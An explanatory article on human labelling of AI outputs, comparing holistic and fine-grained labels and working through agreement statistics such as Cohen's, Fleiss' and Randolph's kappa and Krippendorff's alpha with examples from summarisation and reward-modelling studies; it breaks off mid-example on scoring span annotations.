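# Fine-grained and holistic human labels: annotator agreement, cost and reliability

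## Four kinds of human label and how agreement is measured

Developers and researchers ask people to judge AI outputs such as answers to questions, translations, summaries and medical advice. Each recorded judgment is a label, and the person who gives it is an annotator. A holistic label is a judgment of a whole output, either on its own or compared with another. A fine-grained label is a judgment of one part of an output, one quality of it, or both. For example, an annotator might mark a factual error in the second sentence. Both kinds of label take human time and are sometimes wrong. Researchers disagree about whether finer labels give more consistent information for the same effort, or whether annotators who used to disagree about which output is better now disagree about where an error starts and what to call it.

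### Why people label outputs, and what noise does

Developers use some labels to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose between or rank two or more outputs for the same request. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score any output, and developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, argue that a single score gives little information about a long text because it doesn't show which part people disliked or why. They had annotators mark individual errors instead, and trained one reward model for each type of error.

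People also label outputs to find out how good a system is. For *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge competing translation systems, on the grounds that automatic metrics struggle to keep up with the models. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them from doctors and the rest from two language models. Language models now do some of this judging. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) reports that they match or beat human annotators' reliability on several aspects of text quality. But James also wants researchers to check model judges against a range of human opinions, so human labels remain the standard for comparison.

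Random labelling errors make a real difference between systems harder to detect. Suppose that annotators with perfect judgment would prefer system X to system Y in 60% of comparisons. If real annotators pick the wrong side by accident one time in five, X wins only 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Its lead shrinks from 20 points to 12, and a researcher needs nearly three times as many comparisons to distinguish that lead from chance. Errors like these don't change which system is better on average, but a bias shared by most annotators can. If most of them favour longer answers, the wordier system may win even when its answers are worse.

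Whether disagreements between annotators follow a pattern also matters for training. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement statistics, reports simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine-learning systems generalised well from very noisy labels, provided that the disagreements had no pattern. Far more consistent labels gave worse results when the remaining disagreements had a pattern, because the systems learned it. A reward model trained on the choices of annotators who let wrong dates pass in fluent prose will learn to disregard whether dates are correct.

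### One answer, labelled four ways

Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened and why it mattered to shipping, and a language model produces this reply, Answer A:

> (1) The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea. (2) It opened to ships in November 1896. (3) Ships sailing between Europe and Asia no longer had to go round the south of Africa. (4) The Panama Canal joins the Atlantic Ocean to the Pacific.

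The canal opened in November 1869, so the date in sentence 2 is false. Sentence 4 is true, but nobody asked about Panama. For a comparison, the annotator also needs a second reply, Answer B:

> The Suez Canal opened in November 1869. It was very important for shipping.

Everything in Answer B is true, but it hardly addresses the question of why. One annotator using each of the four methods might submit the following labels.

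| Type of label | What the annotator hands in |
|---|---|
| Span marking | "1896": factual error, major. All of sentence 4: irrelevant, minor. |
| Attribute rating | Answer A: correctness 2 out of 5, relevance 4 out of 5. |
| Written feedback | "The canal opened in 1869, not 1896. Leave out the line about Panama." |
| Pairwise comparison | Answer B is better. |

Span marking means highlighting the stretch of text that contains an error or a merit, often with a category and a severity. In the translation work of Song and colleagues, a major error significantly changes the meaning of the source text, and a minor error is noticeable but doesn't significantly change it. The marks on Answer A show where each problem is and what kind it is, but they don't include an overall verdict. To get one, a researcher has to choose a penalty for each category and severity and add the penalties up. Another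 annotator might have highlighted "in November 1896" or the whole of sentence 2 instead, so researchers who measure agreement on spans must decide how much credit to give near matches.

Missing information is hard to mark as a span because there are no words to highlight. Answer B has no false or irrelevant span but leaves half the question unanswered. Wu and colleagues therefore had their workers judge completeness for the answer as a whole and mark the sentences in the source passages that contained the missing information. Their instructions allowed only one category per span, and irrelevance took priority over factual error. If sentence 4 had given a false date for the Panama Canal, a worker following the rules would have marked it only as irrelevant. Counts of factual errors based on these labels are therefore too low. Unmarked text is also ambiguous, because the annotator may have checked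 sentence 3 and found it right, or may never have checked it.

An attribute rating is a score or a yes/no answer for one named quality. Bologna and colleagues asked physicians to rate correctness, relevance, and whether the answer communicates risks, on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The physicians rated either a whole answer or one highlighted sentence in it. One annotator gives the whole of Answer A a 2 for correctness because the fact the person asked for is wrong. Another gives it a 4 because three of the four sentences are true. They noticed the same error and weighed it differently, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two scores alone.

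Annotators who rate sentence by sentence don't have to do that weighing, because they can simply mark sentence 2 incorrect. The researcher has to do it instead. In one version of their analysis, Bologna and colleagues counted a whole answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant. Under that rule, Answer A is incorrect but relevant, despite mentioning Panama.

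Written feedback is a free-text comment on what is good or bad in an output. It is the only one of the four labels in the table that contains the right date, and it can include reasons, doubts and suggested corrections that a rating form has no space for. However, two comments are hard to compare. An annotator who mentions only the date may have missed the Panama sentence, or may have seen it and thought it harmless. Researchers have to sort the comments into categories before they can calculate agreement, and this sorting is a second round of labelling in which people also disagree.

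A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs, with or without ties. Song and colleagues used a five-point version, in which translators could rate either output better or much better, or the two about the same. A choice of Answer B in the table doesn't include the annotator's reason. An annotator who cares most about accuracy will pick B, while one who wanted an explanation may well pick A. The choice also shows only that one person preferred B to A, not whether B is good. Wu and colleagues collected comparisons from the same group of workers who marked errors for them. The workers compared all six pairs of four outputs for each question, and were told to base their choices on all the errors they could find, without marking them. A conscientious worker therefore searches for errors in much the same way for either kind of label, but a comparison doesn't record most of what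 they find.

Researchers can also combine the four types. Song and colleagues tried having translators mark errors in two translations shown side by side, and a researcher could ask annotators to compare outputs on a single quality.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people give the same label to the same item. Intra-annotator agreement is the extent to which one person gives an item the same label at different times. The simplest measure, called raw or observed agreement, is the fraction of items to which two annotators gave the same label.

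For example, annotators P and Q each decide whether each of the same 100 sentences, taken from answers like the ones above, contains a factual error. A poor model wrote this batch, and each annotator marks 45 sentences as containing an error.

| Error-heavy batch | Q: error | Q: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: error | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| P: no error | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

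They agree on 40 + 50 = 90 sentences, so raw agreement is 0.90. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels will agree half the time, and with three such labels a third of the time. Raw agreement therefore favours schemes with few options, which makes it a poor basis for comparing a yes/no question with a list of ten error types.

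Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. The formula is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what guessing would produce. The bottom of the fraction is the room for improvement over guessing, and the top is how much of that room the annotators filled. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative number means worse than guessing.

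Expected agreement for the error-heavy batch is how often P and Q would agree if they ignored the text and each still called 45% of sentences errors, but at random. Both would say "error" for 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the sentences and "no error" for 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so expected agreement is the sum, 0.505. The corrected figure, called Cohen's kappa, is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.395 / 0.495, or about 0.80.

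### What happens when errors are rare

Now give P and Q another 100 sentences, from a much better model. They again disagree on exactly ten.

| Clean batch | Q: error | Q: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: error | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| P: no error | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.90, as before. But two people who each mark a random 7% of sentences as errors would agree, on average, on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8698 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23.

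Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, though statisticians have called it a paradox and some regard it as a defect of the measure. An annotator who marks every sentence "no error" without reading it will agree with almost anybody on a clean batch, so agreement on the clean sentences is weak evidence that annotators can tell good from bad. The test is whether they find the same rare errors. Artstein and Poesio show that if one annotator gives a rare label to some items, kappa is close to the share of those items that the other annotator labels the same way. P marked seven sentences in the clean batch and Q marked two of those seven, a share of 0.29, which is not far above the kappa of 0.23. If the purpose is to find factual errors, P and Q are doing badly, so the low kappa is appropriate.

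Kappa on such data also rests on very few items, which is a separate objection that their argument does not address. If Q marks one more of the sentences that only P had marked, kappa rises from 0.80 to 0.82 in the error-heavy batch, but from 0.23 to 0.35 in the clean batch. James recommends that researchers publish a confidence interval with every agreement figure, and when errors are rare, a figure without one is close to useless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, has this problem with its refusal labels, nearly all of which are "no". It reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha so that readers can tell erratic judging from an effect of lopsided labels.

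Correcting for chance agreement can even change how tasks rank. Wu and colleagues had two workers label each of 300 answers. The workers agreed on 92% of sentences about factual errors, on 85% of answers about completeness, and on 83% of sub-sentences (the pieces between commas or semicolons) about irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. In the larger body of labels from the same project, about 32% of the sentences used for training had a factual error, 75% of answers were incomplete, and 48% of the sub-sentences had a relevance problem. If chance agreement is calculated from those shares, the corrected figures are roughly 0.82 for facts, 0.60 for completeness and 0.66 for relevance, which puts completeness below relevance. These are rough estimates, and the one for facts is probably too high, because the training set left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. If only 15% of all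 sentences had a factual error, the same 92% would correspond to about 0.69.

### Four coefficients and their ideas of chance

Every coefficient in common use has the form above, or an equivalent one. They differ mainly in what they treat as guessing.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and it estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. If P marks 30% of sentences as errors and Q marks 40%, the calculation uses 30% for P and 40% for Q.

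Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators, provided that every item has the same number of labels. It assumes that all annotators guess with the same label frequencies, which it estimates by pooling everyone's labels. Despite its name, it therefore extends an older coefficient called Scott's pi. Using separate frequencies for each annotator seldom changes the result much. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, where two annotators use one label 30 and 40 times in 100, separate frequencies give a coefficient of 0.348 and pooled frequencies give 0.341.

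Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it measures disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point correctness scale, a researcher can use the squared distance between two scores, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 4 against a 5. A different distance gives a different alpha for the same labels. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in the simplest case of two annotators and plain categories. In Artstein and Poesio's derivation, alpha is closer to Scott's pi, though the difference is tiny on most data.

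Randolph's kappa ignores how often the annotators used each label. It fixes expected agreement at one divided by the number of options, so at 0.5 for a yes/no question whatever the text is like. The four coefficients give these values for the two batches:

| Coefficient | Where expected agreement comes from | Error-heavy batch | Clean batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label frequencies | 0.80 | 0.23 |
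| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label frequencies | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled label frequencies, with a small-sample correction | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Randolph's kappa | Number of options only | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A Randolph's kappa from one study is not comparable with a Fleiss' kappa from another. According to the documentation of the Python statistics library statsmodels, Warrens showed in 2010 that Randolph's kappa is never lower than Fleiss' on the same labels, and on the clean batch the gap is very large. Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa for their physicians, arguing that it captures agreement among experts better than the pooled coefficients do. That choice is defensible where rare errors would make the other coefficients unstable, but a high value may then result either from physicians recognising the same errors or from answers containing few errors.

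Randolph's kappa also depends on the number of options. Raw agreement of 0.90 gives a kappa of 0.80 with two options, 0.85 with three and 0.875 with five. In practice, people usually agree less often when they have more options, which lowers kappa. But Artstein and Poesio warn that a researcher could raise the score on an earlier, two-annotator version of this coefficient simply by adding categories that no annotator would ever use.

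There is no settled threshold for good agreement. On Landis and Koch's scale, which comes from medical research, 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". Krippendorff, writing about the analysis of texts, wanted at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at first allowed tentative ones above 0.67. Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". It is safest to use these values to compare conditions within one study, where the same people label the same outputs and the researcher applies the same coefficient.

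### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement from reliability in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, though many papers use the terms interchangeably. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is how well a measurement distinguishes between items, and researchers calculate it as the variation between items divided by the total variation in the scores. For labels, this is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from annotators or chance.

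How often annotators give the same score doesn't determine how well their scores distinguish between answers. If a strict annotator scores every answer exactly one point below a lenient colleague, they never agree on a score but still put the answers in the same order. A researcher who only needs the order can remove the offset, much as Song and colleagues did when they rescaled each translator's error scores to a common range. If two annotators give almost every answer a 4, they agree nearly all the time, but their scores are nearly useless for telling one answer from another.

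Reliability also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1.0 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) and the annotators' inconsistency adds a variance of 0.5. Reliability is then 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the same annotators label answers from a better model, all about equally good, with a true variance of 0.1, reliability falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, even though the annotators are just as careful. Kappa fell on the clean batch for a similar reason. A low figure may therefore mean that the annotators were inconsistent or that the outputs were similar in quality. Song and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of translation systems of similar quality, so their agreement figures are probably lower than they would have been for a good system and a bad one. Averaging the labels of several annotators raises reliability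 but requires more labels per answer.

None of the coefficients measures accuracy, which is whether a label is right. To measure it, a researcher needs something to check the labels against, such as a reference book or a panel of experts. In the clean batch, P and Q agreed that 88 sentences had no factual error. If a historian then finds false dates in six of those sentences, P and Q were both wrong about all six. Two careful people can both miss a date with two digits swapped, like 1896 for 1869. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses who tell the same false story because they share a prejudice. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, and that tight deadlines may too, because hurried people rely on the same superficial cues.

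Kappa can also be low when most labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio describe a case where 95% of the items belong to one category and two annotators assign labels at random in those proportions. They agree on the common label for about 90% of the items, and that label is correct for about 95% of those. Most of the data are therefore labelled correctly, even though chance-corrected agreement is zero.

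The ten sentences in the clean batch that only one annotator marked are harder to interpret. Q may have overlooked an error that P caught, and would accept it if P pointed it out. Or Q may have considered the point and decided that it was not an error. Kappa is the same in both cases, but an omission calls for more time or a second reader, neither of which will resolve a difference of opinion.

Annotators can check the false date against a fact, but there may be no fact that settles whether the Panama sentence is relevant. One annotator could reasonably mark it as irrelevant because nobody asked about Panama, and another could reasonably leave it unmarked because a person curious about one canal might like to hear about the other. A research team can still get them to agree by writing a rule. In the guidelines of Wu and colleagues, background information counts as relevant if it appears in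 a reference answer that a person wrote beforehand. Annotators who follow that rule will agree about the Panama sentence whenever the reference answer leaves that information out, whether or not the person who asked the question would have minded reading it.

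## The view that finer labels are more consistent

Two annotators can see the same faults in a pair of answers and still disagree about which answer is better. In the Suez Canal example, P picks Answer B because P thinks Answer A's false date is worse than Answer B's missing explanation, and Q picks Answer A because Q thinks the missing explanation is worse. If the researcher had asked whether the date in sentence 2 of Answer A was right and whether Answer B explained why the canal mattered, P and Q would have given the same labels.

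The case for finer labels is that they give annotators fewer chances to disagree. An annotator who judges a whole output has to find possible faults, decide which are real, weigh them against one another and turn the result into a score or a choice. Two people can differ at any of these steps. A yes/no question about one part, with a concrete written definition, removes most of these steps and leaves annotators much less to weigh on their own.

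In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) made the labels about as fine as possible. They broke reference summaries into short single facts and asked crowd workers whether each fact was present in a machine-written summary. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75, which they compared with 0.49 among crowd workers in SummEval, an earlier collection in which people rated whole summaries on several qualities. The narrower question explains only part of this large gap. In a third collection, RealSumm, annotators also checked small units of content, but alpha was only 0.66. The collections used different workers, summaries and instructions, which clearly affect agreement too.

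A second finding from Liu and colleagues is better evidence that personal taste affects answers to broad questions. When annotators judged summaries without a reference summary to check against, their judgments closely followed preferences that had nothing to do with the source article and that favoured longer summaries. Results with and without a reference were almost uncorrelated. The narrow question, asked with a reference, therefore measured something different from the broad one rather than the same thing more precisely. Even consistent answers to it would not tell a researcher which summary readers prefer.

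*STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of errors in story summaries, reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4 for two of its labelling methods, and suggests this is probably because people labelled whole summaries. Bologna and colleagues found that finer labels were more consistent for correctness but not for relevance.

### The claim in reward modelling

In reward modelling, the claim that finer labels are more consistent goes back to Wu and colleagues. They set a five-question qualification task, reviewed about 70 submissions by hand, kept 15 workers and checked their labels throughout the project. Their agreement figures therefore come from selected annotators who received regular feedback.

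The workers looked for errors of relevance, fact and completeness. Their instructions were to make each span as short as possible, with only one piece of information in it. But two workers seldom chose exactly the same boundaries, and Wu and colleagues describe this agreement as low without giving a figure. They then converted the spans into yes/no labels on fixed pieces of text, counting a piece as faulty if a marked span overlapped it. Agreement on these labels was 83% for relevance and 92% for facts, so they were more consistent than the finer spans they came from. Agreement on completeness, which workers judged for the whole answer, was 85%.

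The paper also states that workers agreed more on each of these three labels than on pairwise comparisons, because the labels' definitions were more concrete. This may well be right, but readers cannot check it, because the paper gives no agreement figure for the comparisons in the main text or the appendices. The same workers did both tasks, so a fair test was possible. Raw agreement percentages alone would not have been enough, because a comparison that allows ties has three possible answers and so less chance agreement than a yes/no label.

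The chance-corrected values of 0.66 for relevance, 0.82 for facts and 0.60 for completeness are rough because they use error shares from a larger set of answers than the 300 that two workers labelled, and because they assume that both workers were equally likely to mark errors. The relevance estimate hardly changes with the error share. The researchers discarded relevance spans shorter than five words before training, so the true share of faulty sub-sentences may be above 48%, but even at 60% kappa would be 0.65. The completeness estimate depends far more on the error share. If 85% of the 300 answers were incomplete instead of 75%, kappa would fall from 0.60 to 0.41.

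The figure for facts has another weakness. Irrelevance took priority over factual error, so when two workers both marked a sentence irrelevant, they counted as agreeing that it had no factual error, though neither had checked. In a comparable study, *FABLES* (2024), two readers of the same books agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims from summaries, close to the 92% here, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62.

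Wu and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence. Their reward model for completeness picked the right answer in 70.9% of test pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences and 50% for guessing. They take this as support for the idea that overall judgments are more ambiguous. The preference model had more than twice as many training pairs, so a lack of data doesn't explain its lower accuracy. But the researchers did not ask people to choose the winners in the completeness pairs. They calculated them from how far each answer covered the same source sentences as a worker's corrected version. A fixed rule should be easier for a model to learn than the preferences of 15 people, even if those people would have disagreed just as much about completeness.

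The language model trained on fine-grained labels made fewer errors of all three types than the one trained on preferences. When workers compared the two models' answers overall, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of 200 cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. That is 61 wins to 49, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly three times in ten if the two models were equally good. Finer labels can be more useful for training without being more consistent, because they show where an error is. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) later had annotators mark the spans they liked and disliked and specify why, in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*.

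### Long summaries judged clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for both kinds of label. It begins with a survey of 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 of the papers had people evaluate such summaries, nearly always judging each one as a whole, and only 12 of those 44 reported any measure of agreement. Researchers therefore had almost no evidence for choosing between whole and partial judgments.

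Their own study was about faithfulness, which requires everything in a summary to be stated, heavily implied or logically entailed by the source document. They used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and the rest by language models. For the fine-grained labels, they split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into pieces, often clauses. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each piece, and a summary's score was the percentage of pieces marked as supported. For the holistic labels, three other annotators gave each summary a single rating. The researchers put all the scores on a 100-point scale and calculated the standard deviation of the three annotators' scores for each summary.

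| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary ratings | Spread of clause-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, model prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The clause-based scores were closer together in every row. The first row has the largest gap but is the least reliable comparison, because Krishna and colleagues took its whole-summary ratings from *SQuALITY* (2022), the project that created the story summaries. Its raters had also written summaries for the collection. For each question, they rated two model summaries and one human summary from 1 to 100, with instructions to make the ratings match their order of preference. One rater might give the three summaries 90, 50 and 40 while another gives them 95, 25 and 15. The two would agree about the order, but the differences between their scores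 would add a great deal to the spread.

The biomedical rows give a fairer comparison because one team collected both sets of labels. The whole-summary raters were, if anything, better qualified. All three had long experience of reading research papers and two had doctorates in biomedical fields, while the clause annotators came from a group trained mostly in writing and education. But the whole-summary raters used a much coarser scale, from 0 to 5, so one step is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary a 4 and the third gives it a 3, the spread is about 10 points. Much of the 11.8-point spread could therefore come from single-step differences between raters who nearly agreed. In the last row, where the models had to rephrase more of the source, the advantage of clause labels shrinks to 2.4 points.

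The two groups were also selected differently. To work on clauses, annotators had to score at least 85% on a test in which the researchers had altered half of the clauses to make them false. Six of nine candidates passed. The clause annotators also saw hints, which were source sentences that a program had matched to the clause. A side experiment suggests that the hints didn't push annotators towards the same answers, since kappa was 0.71 without hints and 0.64 with them.

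The selection of annotators probably mattered more. The researchers first tried crowd workers with high approval ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On the test with altered clauses, those workers were right 62% of the time and had a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time and had a kappa of 0.71. The question was equally narrow for both groups, so even a narrow question can produce very poor agreement if the people answering it don't read 5,000 words of source text carefully enough.

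### How much of the gain comes from averaging

The spreads in the table would not be directly comparable even if the annotators and scales were identical, because a whole-summary rating is one judgment and a clause-based score is the average of many. Averages vary less than single judgments, even when the judgments being averaged are no more consistent.

To separate the two effects, suppose that an annotator's labels depart from the truth for two reasons. One is severity, a general tendency to be strict or lenient that pushes all of that person's labels in the same direction. The other is noise, meaning slips and passing doubts that are unrelated from one clause to the next. When several annotators score the same summary, the variance of their scores is then

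severity variance + (noise variance per part / number of parts)

Suppose equally severe annotators each give the wrong answer on a random 10% of clauses. If a yes counts as 100 points and a no as 0, the noise in one label has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 100², or 900, and a standard deviation of 30 points. Averaging the labels for a 20-clause summary reduces the variance to 900 / 20, or 45, and the standard deviation to 6.7 points. The summary scores look steady, yet two such annotators give the same label to only 82% of the clauses, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

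These numbers are close to the real ones. Krishna and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 82% of the clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the biomedical ones. When three people split on a yes/no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so any two annotators agreed on about 88% and 83% of clauses. The biomedical figure is almost exactly what random errors on 10% of clauses would produce. The summaries were also about the right length, averaging a little over 200 words. The researchers count two or three clauses in a 24-word summary, which suggests around 20 clauses each. Averaging over 20 clauses with a 10% error rate gives a spread of 6.7 points, against reported values of 7.3 and 9.3. For the story summaries, the same calculation gives 5.5, against 6.8.

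So labels with ordinary agreement are enough to explain most of the low spread. Chance-corrected agreement on the clauses was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the biomedical articles. Krishna and colleagues give no such coefficient for the whole-summary ratings, so we can't tell from their paper whether a single clause label is more consistent than a single rating. The number of clauses did affect the spread. On the biomedical summaries, whole-summary ratings had the smaller spread when annotators' clause-based scores used 30% of the clauses or fewer, partly because each annotator's score then came from a different random selection of clauses.

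Averaging also makes whole-summary ratings more consistent, if several people provide them. If three raters each have a spread of 11.8 points, the mean of their ratings has a spread of 11.8 / √3, or 6.8, slightly less than the 7.3 of one annotator who works through every clause. Which option is more efficient depends on how long each takes.

This argument is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, even though averaging barely raised their alpha, from 0.753 for single facts to 0.757 for whole summaries scored by adding up the facts. Alpha compares disagreement about the same item with the differences between items, and averaging reduces both. A single fact is either present or absent, which is the largest difference possible, while scores built from a dozen facts mostly lie somewhere in the middle. If the facts in a summary are unrelated to one another, the noise and the real differences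 shrink in the same proportion, so alpha stays the same even though annotators' scores for the same summary are much closer together in points.

The alpha of 0.75 is therefore better evidence for the view than a low spread is, because it measures agreement between individual labels, before any averaging. But it measures agreement only on whether a given fact is present, not on how to divide a summary into facts. Liu and colleagues wrote all the facts themselves and gave every worker the same list, and they acknowledge that other people might have divided the reference summaries differently. Krishna and colleagues also split the text before anyone labelled it, so their annotators could not disagree about where a clause began.

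### Why the average may be all that matters

A defender of finer labels can accept all of this and still argue that the method works. People who evaluate systems rarely care about the label on a single clause; they use the average to learn which system is more faithful. If splitting a summary into 20 questions lets one annotator produce a steadier score, it doesn't matter whether the improvement comes from clearer questions or from averaging.

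The gain can be large. Suppose two systems differ by 5 points, and one annotator scores 50 summaries from each. With a spread of 18.5 points per score, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.7, so a true lead of 5 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The standard error falls to 1.3 if the spread is 6.7, and the lead is then clear. Both standard errors leave out the variation in quality among the summaries, which affects the two methods equally and makes the contrast smaller in practice.

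Krishna and colleagues found that clause labels gave narrower confidence intervals than whole-summary ratings, both for the systems' average scores and for the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics. On the biomedical summaries, the intervals for the correlation had an average width of 0.15 with clause labels and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, with human writers first, on the stories and on the biomedical articles where the models could not copy long phrases. On the ordinary biomedical summaries, one model scored higher than the human writers because it copied so much of its source.

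The shared order is reassuring, but the stories were an easy test because almost any method would rank the human summaries first. In *SQuALITY*, they averaged 94 out of 100 for correctness, while the two models averaged 45 and 35. This gap also affects the correlations. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) reports that one metric based on word overlap had a correlation of 0.6 with human scores on the story summaries, but −0.33 once the human-written summaries were removed. The metric had mostly separated human summaries from machine ones. Clause labels allow a more precise estimate of such a correlation, but the estimate can still be misleading because of the mix of summaries.

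Another drawback of the clause-based average is that it weights all clauses equally. If a summary of a detective story has 20 clauses and its only error is naming the wrong murderer in one of them, it scores 95. A person rating the whole summary would probably score it much lower. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others and that people would find it hard to agree on which. Some of the consistency of clause-based scores therefore comes from replacing each annotator's own weights with the same rule for everyone, which is an advantage only if the rule is reasonable.

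### Strictness does not average away

Averaging over more parts reduces random noise, but not differences in annotators' severity. Two annotators may read the same definition of faithfulness and differ over what "heavily implied" means. If a summary has 20 clauses and the source only implies three of them, a lenient annotator who accepts all three will score it 15 points higher than a strict one who rejects them. If a summary has 100 clauses and 15 are only implied, the gap is still 15 points.

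The table shows the spread between annotators who make random errors on 10% of clauses, first when they are all equally severe and then when their severity varies with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Number of clauses | Spread with equal severity | Spread with varying severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Differences in severity between annotators barely affect the spread when there are few clauses, but they account for most of it when there are many, and adding more clauses cannot bring it below 5 points. Krishna and colleagues reported spreads that were all somewhat higher than noise alone would give, as one would expect if their annotators also differed a little in severity.

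Annotators can differ greatly in strictness when they give overall scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' mean scores on the same 1-to-5 scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. A yes/no question with a clear definition should narrow that range, because nobody has to decide what a 3 means. This would be a real improvement in consistency, separate from averaging, and it may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of label in the faithfulness study. To measure it, a researcher would have the same people label the same outputs in both ways and compare how far each person's average lies from the group's.

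How much an annotator's severity distorts a comparison depends on which annotators score which systems. If each annotator scores both systems, a strict one takes about the same number of points off each, so the difference between the systems is preserved. If one annotator scores system X and another scores system Y, the difference in their strictness becomes part of the difference between the systems' scores. Severity also matters when the goal is to measure an absolute level, such as the share of a medical model's statements that are false. Labeling more clauses doesn't reduce the problem, but adding annotators does, because their strictness partly cancels out.

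Confidence intervals can fail to reflect differences in how strictly annotators score. Krishna and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the three annotators' scores with replacement, separately for each summary. A strict annotator is then left out of some summaries and counted twice in others, so their strictness largely averages out over the whole set, as random noise would. Suppose annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of three annotators will typically be about 3 points too high or too low, however many summaries they read, but resampling this way over 20 summaries would show only about half a point of uncertainty. This problem affects both kinds of label. The narrower intervals for clause labels are good evidence that those labels have less noise, but they don't show how much the scores would change with three different annotators.

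Annotator severity also does not always cancel out when the same people judge both systems. An annotator who accepts only what the source explicitly states will pass nearly every clause from a system that copies the source's sentences but reject many from a system that paraphrases, so the paraphrasing system loses points on every summary. If all three annotators interpret the definition this way, they will agree closely with one another, and the spread between their scores will not reveal the problem.

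## The view that finer labels move disagreement into boundaries and categories

Liu and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues divided their summaries into facts or clauses before labelling, so their annotators only had to answer yes or no. An annotator who marks spans in an undivided text must decide whether there is an error, which words it covers, what kind it is and how serious it is, and annotators can disagree on each of these decisions. If two annotators agree on each decision 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will produce the same complete label only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

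Holistic labels don't record such differences, but the differences still exist. Suppose P and Q both choose Answer B over Answer A in the Suez Canal example. P objects to the false date, while Q never noticed the date and dislikes the sentence about Panama. Their comparisons agree, but they would have marked no words in common. On this view, agreement on holistic labels looks better than it should, and finer labels don't make annotators more consistent but only expose two further kinds of disagreement. In a boundary disagreement, two annotators mark the same error but start or end the span in different places. In a category disagreement, they mark the same passage but name the problem or its severity differently.

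### How to score two sets of spans

Cohen's kappa needs a fixed list of items that both annotators label. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that span marking provides no such list, because each annotator decides how many spans to mark and where. Researchers often use an F1 score instead. It is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of marks the two annotators made, and it runs from 0 to 1. The score depends heavily on what the researchers count as a match.

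In Answer A, P marks "1896" and Q marks "in November 1896". Both have noticed that the date is wrong. A third annotator, R, wrongly believes that the canal opened in a different month and marks "November". None of them marks anything else.

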